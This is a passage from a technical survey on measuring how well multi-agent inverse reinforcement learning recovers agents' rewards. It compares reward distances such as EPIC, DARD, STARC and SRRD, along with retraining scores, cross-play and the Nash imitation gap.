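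But this strictness is useful because EPIC can detect differences that matter under other dynamics. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards in a small grid, one of which has a cliff beside the shortest path. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so retraining in that grid could not distinguish them, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a longer route.

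### The original experiments

Gleave and colleagues' experiments all have a single agent. The paper compares EPIC with two baselines, episode return correlation (ERC) and nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC). ERC is the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes, and the 2019 scores for MA-AIRL may be based on it. NPEC uses gradient descent to find the rescaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other, then divides the remaining distance by the distance that would remain if the first reward were zero.

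The first test used hand-written rewards for a point that accelerates along a line towards the origin. One reward was sparse, given only near the origin, and another was a shaped version of it. The EPIC distance between such equivalent pairs was less than 0.001. For one of the pairs, NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 because its search had not found the right potential, and ERC gave 0.56.

ERC fails when episodes start in different states, because shaping subtracts φ(s₀) from the return and φ(s₀) then varies between episodes. With large enough potentials, this term dominates the returns and can push the distance towards 0 or 1, whatever the underlying rewards are. The particle tasks start from random positions, so correlating returns there doesn't remove the effect of shaping.

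In the second test, Gleave and colleagues checked whether distance from the true reward predicts the success of retraining, using a maze where a point had to get round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by regression on true reward values, from preferences between trajectory segments, and with two versions of AIRL, the single-agent predecessor of MA-AIRL. They also wrote a trick reward, Mirage, which matches the true one except for a larger payoff near a spot that agents rarely visit. They measured EPIC distance on data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward, with nine runs each, in both the original maze and one with the wall moved.

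| Reward | EPIC: random | EPIC: expert | EPIC: mixture | True return, same maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
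| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

On the mixture data, EPIC separates the rewards that train good policies from those that don't, even in the new maze. It ranks the four learned rewards in the same order on all three kinds of data. The baselines depend more on the data. On random data, the NPEC distance from the true reward is 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but on expert data it is only about twice as large.

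The table is weaker evidence for finer distinctions, because its rewards are all either close to the true reward or far from it. Among the close rewards, the policies trained on preferences did better in the new maze than those trained on the true reward, which can only reflect imperfect training. Gleave and colleagues' measurements during reward learning are more persuasive, because distance and regret also fell together at intermediate stages.

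Two results in the table are especially relevant to multi-agent work. First, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Good imitation therefore hid a bad reward in AIRL, the method MA-AIRL builds on. Second, Mirage looks almost perfect on expert data, which is the kind of data that people evaluating multi-agent methods most often have. The table isn't a fair comparison of methods, because regression and preference learning had access to information about the true reward.

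### What EPIC misses in a game

In a one-shot game, adding a function of the other agents' actions to an agent's reward doesn't change its best responses, but EPIC does not remove this addition. In an illustrative example, not a published result, two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The recovered reward for one player adds 10 whenever the partner plays B.

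| Own action, partner's action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 10 |
| B, A | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 11 |

Under both rewards, the player gets exactly 1 more by matching the partner than by not matching. Applying EPIC directly means treating the game as a single state and the pair of actions as one action. The canonical form then only subtracts the average reward, so the added 10 remains. The correlation is 0.10, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.67, close to the 0.71 of unrelated rewards.

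EPIC also shares the PCC's opposite error: the Chicken reward with the swapped payoffs has a distance of only 0.08 from the true one.

Whether the added 10 is harmless depends on the use. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) calls such terms the nonstrategic component of a game, and shows that they do not change the equilibria but strongly affect how good those equilibria are for the players. In the example, the player is truly indifferent between both players choosing A and both choosing B, but the recovered reward makes the second outcome worth 10 more, which would mislead anyone choosing an outcome on the player's behalf.

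The regret bound doesn't apply directly to games either. With joint actions, it limits the loss of a planner who controls every agent, but separate agents may settle in a poor equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi instead use the largest regret of any agent in the true game. Their analysis implies that if the recovered rewards are within ε of the true ones everywhere, and the transition probabilities are known, this regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any equilibrium of the recovered game. That bound uses raw reward differences, so shaping must be removed first. An average distance such as EPIC would also need data on what happens when one agent deviates, and recordings of experts in equilibrium contain little of it.

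### Comparing rewards with the partner held fixed

One fix is to average both rewards over the partner's policy and compare them in the resulting single-agent problem. Suppose the partner in the matching game plays A 75% of the time. The true reward averages 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the recovered reward averages 3.25 for A and 2.75 for B. A scores 0.5 higher than B under both rewards, so the distance is 0.

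*Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) used the same averaging before EPIC existed. In the simulation, two players compete for a ball on a grid of 20 squares. A multi-agent method inferred a reward for every pair of actions, while a single-agent method inferred one for the player's own action only. To compare the two, Lin and colleagues averaged the multi-agent reward over the opponent's policy. They judged from plots how well each method recovered the true rewards. The multi-agent rewards overlapped considerably with the true ones, while the single-agent rewards were mostly far from them.

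With this repair, the result holds only for the partner used in the averaging. In the matching game, a reward of 0.5 for playing A and 0 for playing B, whatever the partner does, also gets a distance of 0 when the partner plays A three times in four. If the partner plays A only one time in four, the true reward favours B, this one still favours A, and the distance is 1. In Chicken, the swapped reward gets a distance of 0 if the partner goes straight more than 10% of the time, and 1 if the partner does so less often. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with several partners and report each distance, since an average could hide a partner with whom the reward fails.

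With a single state and two actions, the distance can only be 0 or 1 (unless the agent is indifferent), because two points always lie on a line. Larger problems give intermediate values. But if the partner's behaviour depends on the state, averaging turns an added function of the partner's actions into a function of the state, which EPIC generally doesn't remove. EPIC should keep this function when the agent can influence later states. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, subtracting 3 whenever the partner cooperates changed the best first move. When the agent can't influence later states, the difference is harmless, but EPIC still counts it as an error.

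### A distance made for games

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, define a distance for one-shot games that needs no fixed partner. For each combination of the other players' actions, they subtract a player's average payoff over its own actions:

$$\tilde r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) = r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_i|}\sum_{a_i'} r_i(a_i',a_{-i})$$

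Here |𝒜_i| is the number of player i's actions. The subtraction removes any payoff term that depends only on the other players' actions. Marris and colleagues then scale each player's payoffs to length 1 and measure the angle, from 0 to π, between that player's payoffs in the two games. The total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles.

The two rewards in the matching game correctly have an angle of 0. The swapped Chicken reward has an angle of only 0.22, because the large penalty for a crash dominates. Marris and colleagues also propose a two-player version that scales the payoffs separately for each action of the opponent. This version gives the swapped preference as much weight as the crash, but it also treats a crash payoff of −2 as equivalent to −10, although the best way to drive differs between the two.

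Neither version is safe for games with several steps, because both ignore functions of the other agents' actions that are added to the reward, even when the agent can influence those actions.

### No multi-agent scores so far

No published study appears to use EPIC, or a distance designed for games, to compare rewards recovered from several agents with the true ones. Marris and colleagues mention recovering payoffs from observed equilibrium behaviour only as a direction for research. Single-agent evaluations do use EPIC. For example, *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports it for recovered rewards on five simulated robot tasks.

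The nearest multi-agent use of EPIC is in Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They recovered rewards from the behaviour of teams with different strategies in the game StarCraft II and in a simulated drone-swarm battle. A classifier then matched each reward to a team by finding the most similar labelled rewards. Across three inverse reinforcement learning methods, the classifier using EPIC identified the correct StarCraft team 74% to 78% of the time, at most 1.8 percentage points more than with plain Pearson distance. For the drones, EPIC's advantage ranged from 0.6 to 11.2 points.

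These results show that removing shaping can help distinguish teams, but they don't measure recovery, because the classifier never compares a recovered reward with the true one. In StarCraft, Nyanhongo and colleagues also treated the whole team as one agent, whose state included the number of units on each side and whose action was the number of units attacking. This avoids the problem of partners, but it leaves untested whether a method recovered each agent's own reward.

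## Distances for impossible and unsampled transitions: DARD, STARC and SRRD

EPIC averages a reward over randomly paired states, so it needs reward values for many transitions that no agent can make. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with a 10 × 10 grid, whose 100 squares give 100 × 100 ordered pairs and therefore at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. An agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 of them. A neural network also returns rewards for the impossible transitions, but its training does not ensure that those values are correct.

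*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* measures how impossible transitions distort EPIC distances in a task called Bouncing Balls, where one agent steers towards a goal among balls that move at random. A state includes every ball's position and velocity, so pairing two states at random creates an impossible transition in which all the balls jump at once. One test reward matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it earned an average true return of 12.2, about the same as agents trained on the shaped reward (12.0). Yet on data from a random policy, the test reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, close to the 0.71 for unrelated rewards.

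Learned rewards had the same problem. A network fitted to the shaped reward on real transitions had an EPIC distance of 0.69, while one fitted to the random pairs that EPIC uses had a distance of 0.014. Agents did equally well with both, so the difference came from the impossible transitions. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the networks' inputs included squared distances between the two states, which become huge for impossible jumps.

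Sometimes the evaluator can't query the reward and has only recorded transitions with their rewards. EPIC's sampling formula still divides by the full number of pairs, so every missing reward counts as zero. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues set the reward to 1 everywhere and added random shaping. The canonical value of any transition should then be 0. Over 1,000 random shapings, the value for one transition had a standard deviation of 0 when the sample contained every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

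### DARD: sampling from a transition model

The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps EPIC's two stages but draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state the model predicts after s, and S″ is a state it predicts after s′. In EPIC, the corresponding states could be any states, not just predicted ones. The terms still cancel any shaping, and the final distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards.

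The last term is still imperfect because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the agent may be unable to move between them in one step. In the open part of the grid, each square has four successors, which gives 16 pairs. In nine of these pairs the squares are neighbours, and in the other seven they are three squares apart. EPIC's random pairs can be up to 18 squares apart.

The clearest comparison comes from Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. The paper learned one reward by regression on the shaped reward's values and another from preferences between trajectory segments. It then trained new policies on each and scored them on the true reward:

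| Reward | True return | EPIC: random data | EPIC: expert data | DARD: random data | DARD: expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 82.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression | 82.3 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.184 |
| Preferences | 32.8 | 0.165 | 0.170 | 0.064 | 0.251 |

EPIC places the preference-trained reward closer to the true reward, although policies trained on it earned less than half as much as those trained on the other reward. This reversal could be chance, since the gap on random data is only about 1.5 standard errors over five runs. Even so, EPIC fails to distinguish a reward that trains excellent policies from one that trains poor ones. DARD ranks the two correctly, by about 4.8 standard errors on random data and 3.6 on expert data.

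The order in which DARD ranks rewards on a given dataset is much more informative than the size of the distances. The good reward has a distance of 0.184 on expert data, while the bad one has a distance of 0.064 on random data, so an evaluator who compared distances across datasets would pick the wrong reward. Changing the dataset also doesn't shift the distances in a consistent direction. In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward was closer to the true reward on expert data (0.013) than on random data (0.028).

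DARD also does badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used to test EPIC, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 on random data, but an EPIC distance of only 0.015. Making each time step five times longer, so that rewards changed more from one step to the next, reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. The Reacher test also used longer time steps, and added a reward for reaching the goal, to make rewards vary more between steps. These changes favoured DARD. Simple Spread and Simple Push have smooth rewards based on distance, so DARD could be unreliable there.

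The transition model can be learned from data. In Reacher, a learned model preserved the order of the rewards, but on expert data it lowered the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143. Errors in the model can therefore make a recovered reward look better than it is.

### STARC: bounding regret from both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances. Each member has three parts: a canonicalisation c, a norm n that measures a reward's size, and a metric m that measures the distance between the rescaled rewards:

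$$d(R,\hat R)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))},\ \frac{c(\hat R)}{n(c(\hat R))}\right)$$

A canonical reward of zero everywhere stays as it is, which avoids dividing by zero.

The canonicalisation has to remove both potential shaping and any shift of reward between possible next states that keeps the average the same. Suppose an action leaves a landmark free or occupied with equal probability, depending on what a partner does. Rewards of 0 and 10 for the two outcomes have the same effect on the agent's choices as a reward of 5 for both. EPIC treats these two reward functions as different, but STARC treats them as equivalent as long as the partner's behaviour stays the same.

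One suitable canonicalisation uses the value function V^π of any fixed policy π, such as random play:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The average covers only next states that can follow s and a, so rewards for impossible transitions have no effect. In the two-state world used to illustrate EPIC, where every step is possible, a random policy has value 0.75 from x and 0.25 from y. The adjusted reward for the step from x to y is 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, the same as under EPIC.

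DARD lacks this protection. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that an agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two reward functions are zero on every transition in the cycle but differ on impossible transitions. Every policy gets zero return under both, yet their DARD distance is above zero.

The main theoretical result concerns worst-case regret. Let G_R(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R, and suppose that the recovered reward R̂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Someone who follows R̂ might then switch from π₁ to π₂. For every STARC distance there is a constant U such that the loss from any such switch satisfies

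$$G_R(\pi_1)-G_R(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\,\Big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi)-\min_\pi G_R(\pi)\Big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

There is also a positive constant L such that, for at least one such switch,

$$G_R(\pi_1)-G_R(\pi_2)\ \ge\ L\,\Big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi)-\min_\pi G_R(\pi)\Big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

Either bound is easy to satisfy alone. A measure that gives a distance of 1 to every pair of different rewards satisfies the upper bound with U = 1, since no loss can exceed the full range of returns. But using it would mean rejecting every recovered reward that differs from the true one only by harmless shaping. A measure that always gives 0 satisfies the lower bound, but using it would mean accepting any recovered reward. When a measure satisfies both bounds, a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means that some switch would cause a large loss.

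EPIC has no lower bound of this kind. Its upper bound also depends on the size of the true reward rather than on the range of returns that policies can achieve. If the layout of the landmarks changes the return by hundreds and the agent's choices change it by 1, a loss of 1 is total failure, but it is negligible relative to the size of the reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, so in that sense STARC can't be improved much. But the factors may be large, and they depend on the environment, so a STARC distance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a particular loss. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions.

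### How well STARC predicts regret, and what it costs

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. They correlated each distance with the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance built from value functions, with the same norms in all three. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. They tried 223 measures, so the best score is partly due to selection, but the value-function canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 matched comparisons. The correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation fell to 0.052 with an unsuitable pair of norms.

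Dynamic programming computes the value functions exactly in small environments, but in large ones the evaluator has to train a value network for each reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider that it takes little computation, because the policy stays fixed and the evaluator only needs to sample from the environment. For N agents with separate rewards, though, the evaluator needs 2N value functions, one for each true and each recovered reward, and has to retrain them for every new set of partners.

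Sampling also makes the distances hard to interpret. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to four others, on a scale where opposite rewards should be 2 apart. A shaped copy of the true reward should have scored 0 but scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is correct, but an evaluator who saw only the 0.90 might reject a perfectly recovered reward. Any STARC score from a continuous task should therefore be reported with the score of a shaped copy of the true reward, estimated in the same way.

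### SRRD: working from recorded transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues designed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for samples with many missing transitions. Its canonical form has eight terms. Write R̄(X, Y) for the average reward for moving from X to Y with a random action, where X and Y can be single states or sets of states:

$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(s,S_2) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4)\\ &+ \gamma^2 \bar R(S_1,S_5) - \gamma \bar R(S_2,S_6)\\ &+ \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2 \bar R(S_4,S_5)\end{aligned}$$

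In the sample, S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ contains the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ contains the states that follow those in S₂.

The first line combines DARD's local averages with an average over the whole sample, as in EPIC. Alone, it would leave some shaping, because the potentials of S₁ to S₄ don't cancel. The other four terms remove those potentials. The first six terms pair states only with their own successors, so the sample usually contains the transitions they need. The last two terms pair states that may not be connected, but they always include some recorded transitions, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃.

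The theoretical case for SRRD over the others is weak. Nyanhongo and colleagues bound the shaping left by missing transitions, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. But the worst-case bound on the leftover shaping itself is 2M for all three, so the ranking comes entirely from dividing by the number of remaining terms, which is six for SRRD, three for DARD and two for EPIC.

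The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it on 20 by 20 grids, using between 1 and 2,000 episodes of random movement. The distance between the two rewards should be 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When agents could move only to adjacent squares, coverage stayed below 10%, and EPIC was barely better than a plain Pearson distance.

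SRRD can still be far from the correct distance. In another test, the researchers compared two shaped samples of a reward that AIRL had inferred on a 15 by 15 grid. The correct distance was again 0. SRRD gave 0.58 when the samples contained every possible transition and between 0.56 and 0.64 with partial samples, while EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. A distance of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of 0.33.

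Averaging only over recorded transitions, instead of counting missing ones as zero, generally made all three distances more accurate. Filling in the missing rewards by regression also improved accuracy when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but usually reduced it when the reward was irregular.

### Drone Combat and StarCraft II

Nyanhongo and colleagues left Drone Combat and StarCraft II out of the coverage tests because their state and action spaces were too large to measure coverage. Both appear only in the test where a classifier matches rewards to the teams that produced the behaviour. Each domain had ten kinds of team, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for the game's own score and for rewards from three inverse methods: maximum entropy, AIRL and PTIRL. PTIRL looks for rewards that rank a team's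 trajectories above those of other teams.

| Domain and reward | Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Combat, game score | 67.1 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 73.9 |
| Drone Combat, maximum entropy | 70.3 | 77.7 | 73.2 | 76.7 |
| Drone Combat, AIRL | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Drone Combat, PTIRL | 52.5 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 78.3 |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| StarCraft II, maximum entropy | 72.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
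| StarCraft II, AIRL | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| StarCraft II, PTIRL | 77.2 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 79.8 |

SRRD has the highest accuracy in six of the eight rows. But with inferred rewards, its lead over EPIC in StarCraft is at most 1.7 percentage points, and its only large gain is for PTIRL in Drone Combat. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that inferred rewards may differ in ways other than potential shaping, and none of these distances removes those differences.

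Neither the StarCraft test nor the drone test recovers a separate reward for each agent. The StarCraft test treats the team as a single decision-maker. The paper is less explicit about how it encoded the joint behaviour of the ten drones and ship in the drone test, but all three inverse methods are single-agent and each produces one reward for the whole team.

### Why several agents make coverage worse

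On the 10 by 10 grid, less than 4% of the ordered pairs of states are possible in one step. With two agents there are 10,000 joint states and 100 million ordered pairs, of which fewer than 160,000, or 0.16%, are possible in one step. With three agents the share is below 0.0064%. Almost all the pairs that EPIC draws at random are therefore impossible transitions when there are several agents.

Joint actions also weaken the regret bounds. SRRD's upper bound on regret is like EPIC's but with 32 in place of 16, and SRRD has no lower bound. Both upper bounds are proportional to K, which measures how much more often an optimal policy makes some transition than the coverage data do. Suppose each agent has five actions, the data come from random play, and the optimal policies always take one particular action. Even if the data cover every state often enough, K is at least 5 for one agent and 125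 for three. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of 1 or −1, SRRD's bound for three agents is at least 80,000 times the distance. Regret can't exceed 40 with these values, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.0005.

Expert recordings can also miss transitions that are possible but rare. If each of three agents takes its preferred action 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three will take other actions in the same step about 0.01% of the time. Yu and colleagues' 200 episodes of 50 steps would contain about one such step.

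Holding the partners' policies fixed reduces the problem, because the data then need to cover only one agent's actions. The partners become part of the transition model, which an evaluator with a simulator can sample by running their policies.

STARC also handles reward terms that depend only on the partners' actions better than EPIC does. When the partners are fixed and the agent has no influence on later states, adding such a term changes every policy's return by the same amount. STARC's value functions cancel the term exactly, but EPIC can count it as an error. If the agent does influence later states and the term changes which policies are better, the STARC distance reflects the difference.

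### Why the bounds don't carry over to equilibrium play

All these regret bounds assume a single optimiser and fixed transition probabilities. When several agents retrain on their recovered rewards, each agent's partners behave differently, which changes the transition probabilities that agent faces.

The Chicken reward that swaps the two payoffs for facing a yielding driver can have a STARC distance of 0 when measured on the experts and still produce the wrong behavior after retraining. Suppose the experts are in the symmetric logit equilibrium at λ = 1, where each goes straight 22% of the time. Against such a partner, swerving is better under both the true reward and the recovered one. Because there is only one state and two actions, this agreement makes the STARC distance 0 for both drivers. The bound correctly implies that neither loses anything by following the recovered reward against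 its old partner. But under the recovered reward, swerving is better whatever the other driver does, so two drivers who retrain on it will both always swerve. Each could then gain 1 under the true reward by going straight.

Even perfectly recovered rewards don't determine the outcome. Two drivers trained on the true rewards of Chicken may settle on either of the equilibria in which one goes straight and the other swerves. The first driver gets +1 in one and −1 in the other. No distance between rewards can predict this difference, because the recovered and true rewards are identical in both cases.

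A weaker guarantee still holds if the evaluator first retrains the agents, then holds each agent's new partners fixed and computes the STARC distance in the resulting single-agent problem. If the agent's policy is optimal in that problem under its recovered reward, the upper bound limits how much the agent could gain under the true reward by changing only its own policy. However, having to retrain first removes much of the reason for using a distance. Skalse and colleagues leave a proper multi-agent theory to future work.

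### Choosing a distance

The choice depends mainly on where the evaluator can get trustworthy reward values, but the amount of computation matters too. With N_V transitions to compare and N_M state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC's computation grows with the larger of N_V × N_M and N_M², and SRRD's with N_V × N_M². With 1,000 of each, that is roughly a million operations for EPIC and a billion for SRRD. DARD's computation depends on how many actions it tries from each state. The Reacher test used 16, which gives 256 combinations per transition for the term that requires the most computation. Three agents with 16 actions each would have 4,096 joint actions and about 17 million combinations per transition, so the evaluator would have to sample them or hold the other agents fixed.

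| What the evaluator has | Suitable distance | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that depend only on the arrival state | Plain Pearson distance, which equals EPIC here | Narrow data |
| Hand-written rewards that are valid for every transition, and dynamics that may change | EPIC | Differences that don't matter under the actual dynamics |
| A small game with known transition probabilities | STARC, computed exactly for each agent with its partners fixed | A new calculation for each set of partners |
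| A simulator and enough computing power to train value networks | STARC, estimated from samples | Noise, which a shaped copy of the true reward can reveal |
| A transition model and a smaller budget | DARD | Rewards that barely change between neighbouring transitions; errors in a learned model |
| Recorded transitions only | SRRD, averaging over recorded transitions | Large distances even between equivalent rewards |

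## Training new agents on the recovered reward

No distance between rewards can predict which equilibrium a group of agents will reach, so a further test is to train agents on the recovered reward and observe their behavior. Jeon and colleagues ran each inverse reinforcement learning method for 50,000 episodes on small tasks and froze the resulting rewards. They then trained new policies on the frozen rewards for another 50,000 episodes and scored those policies on the true reward.

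The policies that an inverse method learns alongside its reward can do well even when new agents trained on that reward fail, as happened with AIRL in Gleave and colleagues' maze. Scoring those policies would take less compute than training new agents, but it can miss this failure. A new agent learns only from the frozen reward, and it starts by acting more or less at random, so it visits states that the earlier learner had long stopped visiting. If the discriminator has had no recent data from those states, the reward there may steer the new agent in the wrong direction.

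### Normalised score similarity

Agents in the same game can have rewards on very different scales. Jeon and colleagues therefore measure each agent's score relative to two reference points, random play and expert play. They call the average over the agents normalised score similarity (NSS):

$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{score}_i-\text{random}_i}{\text{expert}_i-\text{random}_i}$$

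Here score_i is agent i's average true return, expert_i is the return of the corresponding expert, and random_i is agent i's return when all agents choose their actions uniformly at random. The NSS is 1 when agents score like the experts and 0 when they score like random agents.

Suppose agent 1 scores −14, the expert scores −10, and a random agent scores −50. Agent 1's term is then 36/40 = 0.9. If agent 2 scores 3, where the expert scores 5 and a random agent scores 1, its term is 2/4 = 0.5. The NSS is the mean of the two terms, 0.7.

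Suppose instead that the two agents are opponents, and agent 2's mistakes allow agent 1 to score 10. Agent 1's term rises to 60/40 = 1.5, agent 2's is still 0.5, and the NSS, which is their average, is 1. This looks like perfect recovery, although agent 2 is only halfway between random and expert play.

An agent's term can even rise when the agent gets worse. In Jeon and colleagues' version of keep-away, the expert adversary scores 44.4 but a random one scores 114.4, presumably because its random opponent rarely gets near the target. This makes the denominator negative, so the adversary's term rises as its true score falls. An adversary that learned nothing and stayed out of the way could push the NSS above 1. Reporting each agent's score next to the reference scores would reveal both problems.

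### The 2020 results

Jeon and colleagues tested MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL and their own MA-DAAC on keep-away, cooperative communication and cooperative navigation, with 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations and ten runs of each combination. They then trained new agents, using g as the reward for MA-AIRL and MA-DAAC and log D for MA-GAIL.

They also compared a decentralised discriminator, which receives one agent's own observations and actions, with a centralised one, which receives all the agents' observations and has a separate output for each agent.

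With 200 demonstrations, the policies learned alongside the rewards were almost indistinguishable from the experts. Converted to NSS, their average scores lie between 0.97 and 1.04 for every method, discriminator and task. The scores after retraining are very different:

| Method and discriminator | Keep-away | Communication | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL, decentralised | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
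| MA-GAIL, centralised | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| MA-AIRL, decentralised | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| MA-AIRL, centralised | 1.07 | 0.76 | −0.30 |
| MA-DAAC, decentralised | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| MA-DAAC, centralised | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The most striking case is centralised MA-AIRL in navigation. The policies it learned alongside the reward had an average return of −78.4, close to the experts' −77.1. New agents trained on the same reward averaged −208.9, worse than random play (−178.6).

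More demonstrations led to lower scores. In navigation, the NSS of centralised MA-AIRL was 0.29 with 50 demonstrations, −0.01 with 100 and −0.30 with 200, and the scores of the other two methods also fell. The reason isn't obvious, because the policies learned alongside the MA-AIRL rewards scored about the same with all three amounts of data.

In the communication task, the NSS of decentralised MA-AIRL improved from 0.73 with 50 demonstrations to 0.98 with 200. Jeon and colleagues say the number of demonstrations has a negligible effect on small tasks, but that fits the imitation scores much better than these retraining scores.

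Decentralised discriminators have far fewer inputs, which makes them easier to train. Jeon and colleagues say these discriminators can still learn coordination, because each batch of expert data contains what all the agents did at the same moment and because the training algorithm evaluates joint behaviour. The comparison with centralised discriminators is confounded because only the decentralised rewards include actions. But Jeon and colleagues say the centralised version did slightly better without actions, so this difference probably doesn't account for the failures in navigation.

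Decentralised rewards can't simply leave out the agent's actions. In the communication task, the speaker observes only the target's colour, which never changes during an episode, so a reward based on that observation alone would be the same whatever message the speaker sent.

MA-DAAC may outperform MA-AIRL with centralised discriminators because it also trains its discriminator on older episodes. MA-AIRL uses the learner's latest episodes, and Jeon and colleagues suspect that its discriminator overfits to them. MA-DAAC samples from a replay buffer of 1.25 million steps, enough to hold all 50,000 episodes of 25 steps. Its training data therefore still include the clumsy early behaviour that a new agent will repeat.

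### Pairing learned agents with experts

In keep-away, a retrained agent may score high only because its retrained opponent is weak. Cross-play removes this ambiguity by pairing each learned agent with an expert. In cooperative tasks, where all agents share one true reward, the team's return is a usable score without cross-play.

Yu and colleagues used cross-play in keep-away to test the policies learned alongside the rewards. They count a learned agent as better if its own return is higher and its opponent's is lower. The expert agent heading for the target averaged a return of −6.804 against the expert adversary, −6.919 against MA-GAIL's adversary and −7.367 against MA-AIRL's, with a reported spread of about 0.3 in each case.

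By this measure, MA-AIRL's adversary was better than the expert it learned from. If the experts had been in a Nash equilibrium and the two agents' rewards had been exact opposites, no adversary could have held the expert agent below −6.804 on average. Either the difference is noise, or one of those conditions did not hold.

Cross-play can fail to detect that a policy is exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the equilibrium expert chooses each action a third of the time. Every policy averages 0 against this expert, including one that always plays rock. That policy would therefore get the same cross-play score as the expert, although an opponent who noticed the pattern could beat it every round.

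### Regret and distance from equilibrium

Regret detects this weakness, because the opponent could gain by switching to paper. Freihaut and Ramponi propose the largest regret of any agent, measured under the true reward, as the standard score for policies obtained through multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. They call it the Nash imitation gap:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi)=\max_i\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \big[V_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})-V_i(\hat\pi)\big]$$

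The policies being tested are π̂, and a gap of 0 means that they form a Nash equilibrium of the true game. Some papers add up the agents' regrets instead of taking the largest. If both players always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the gap is 1 using the largest regret and 2 using the sum.

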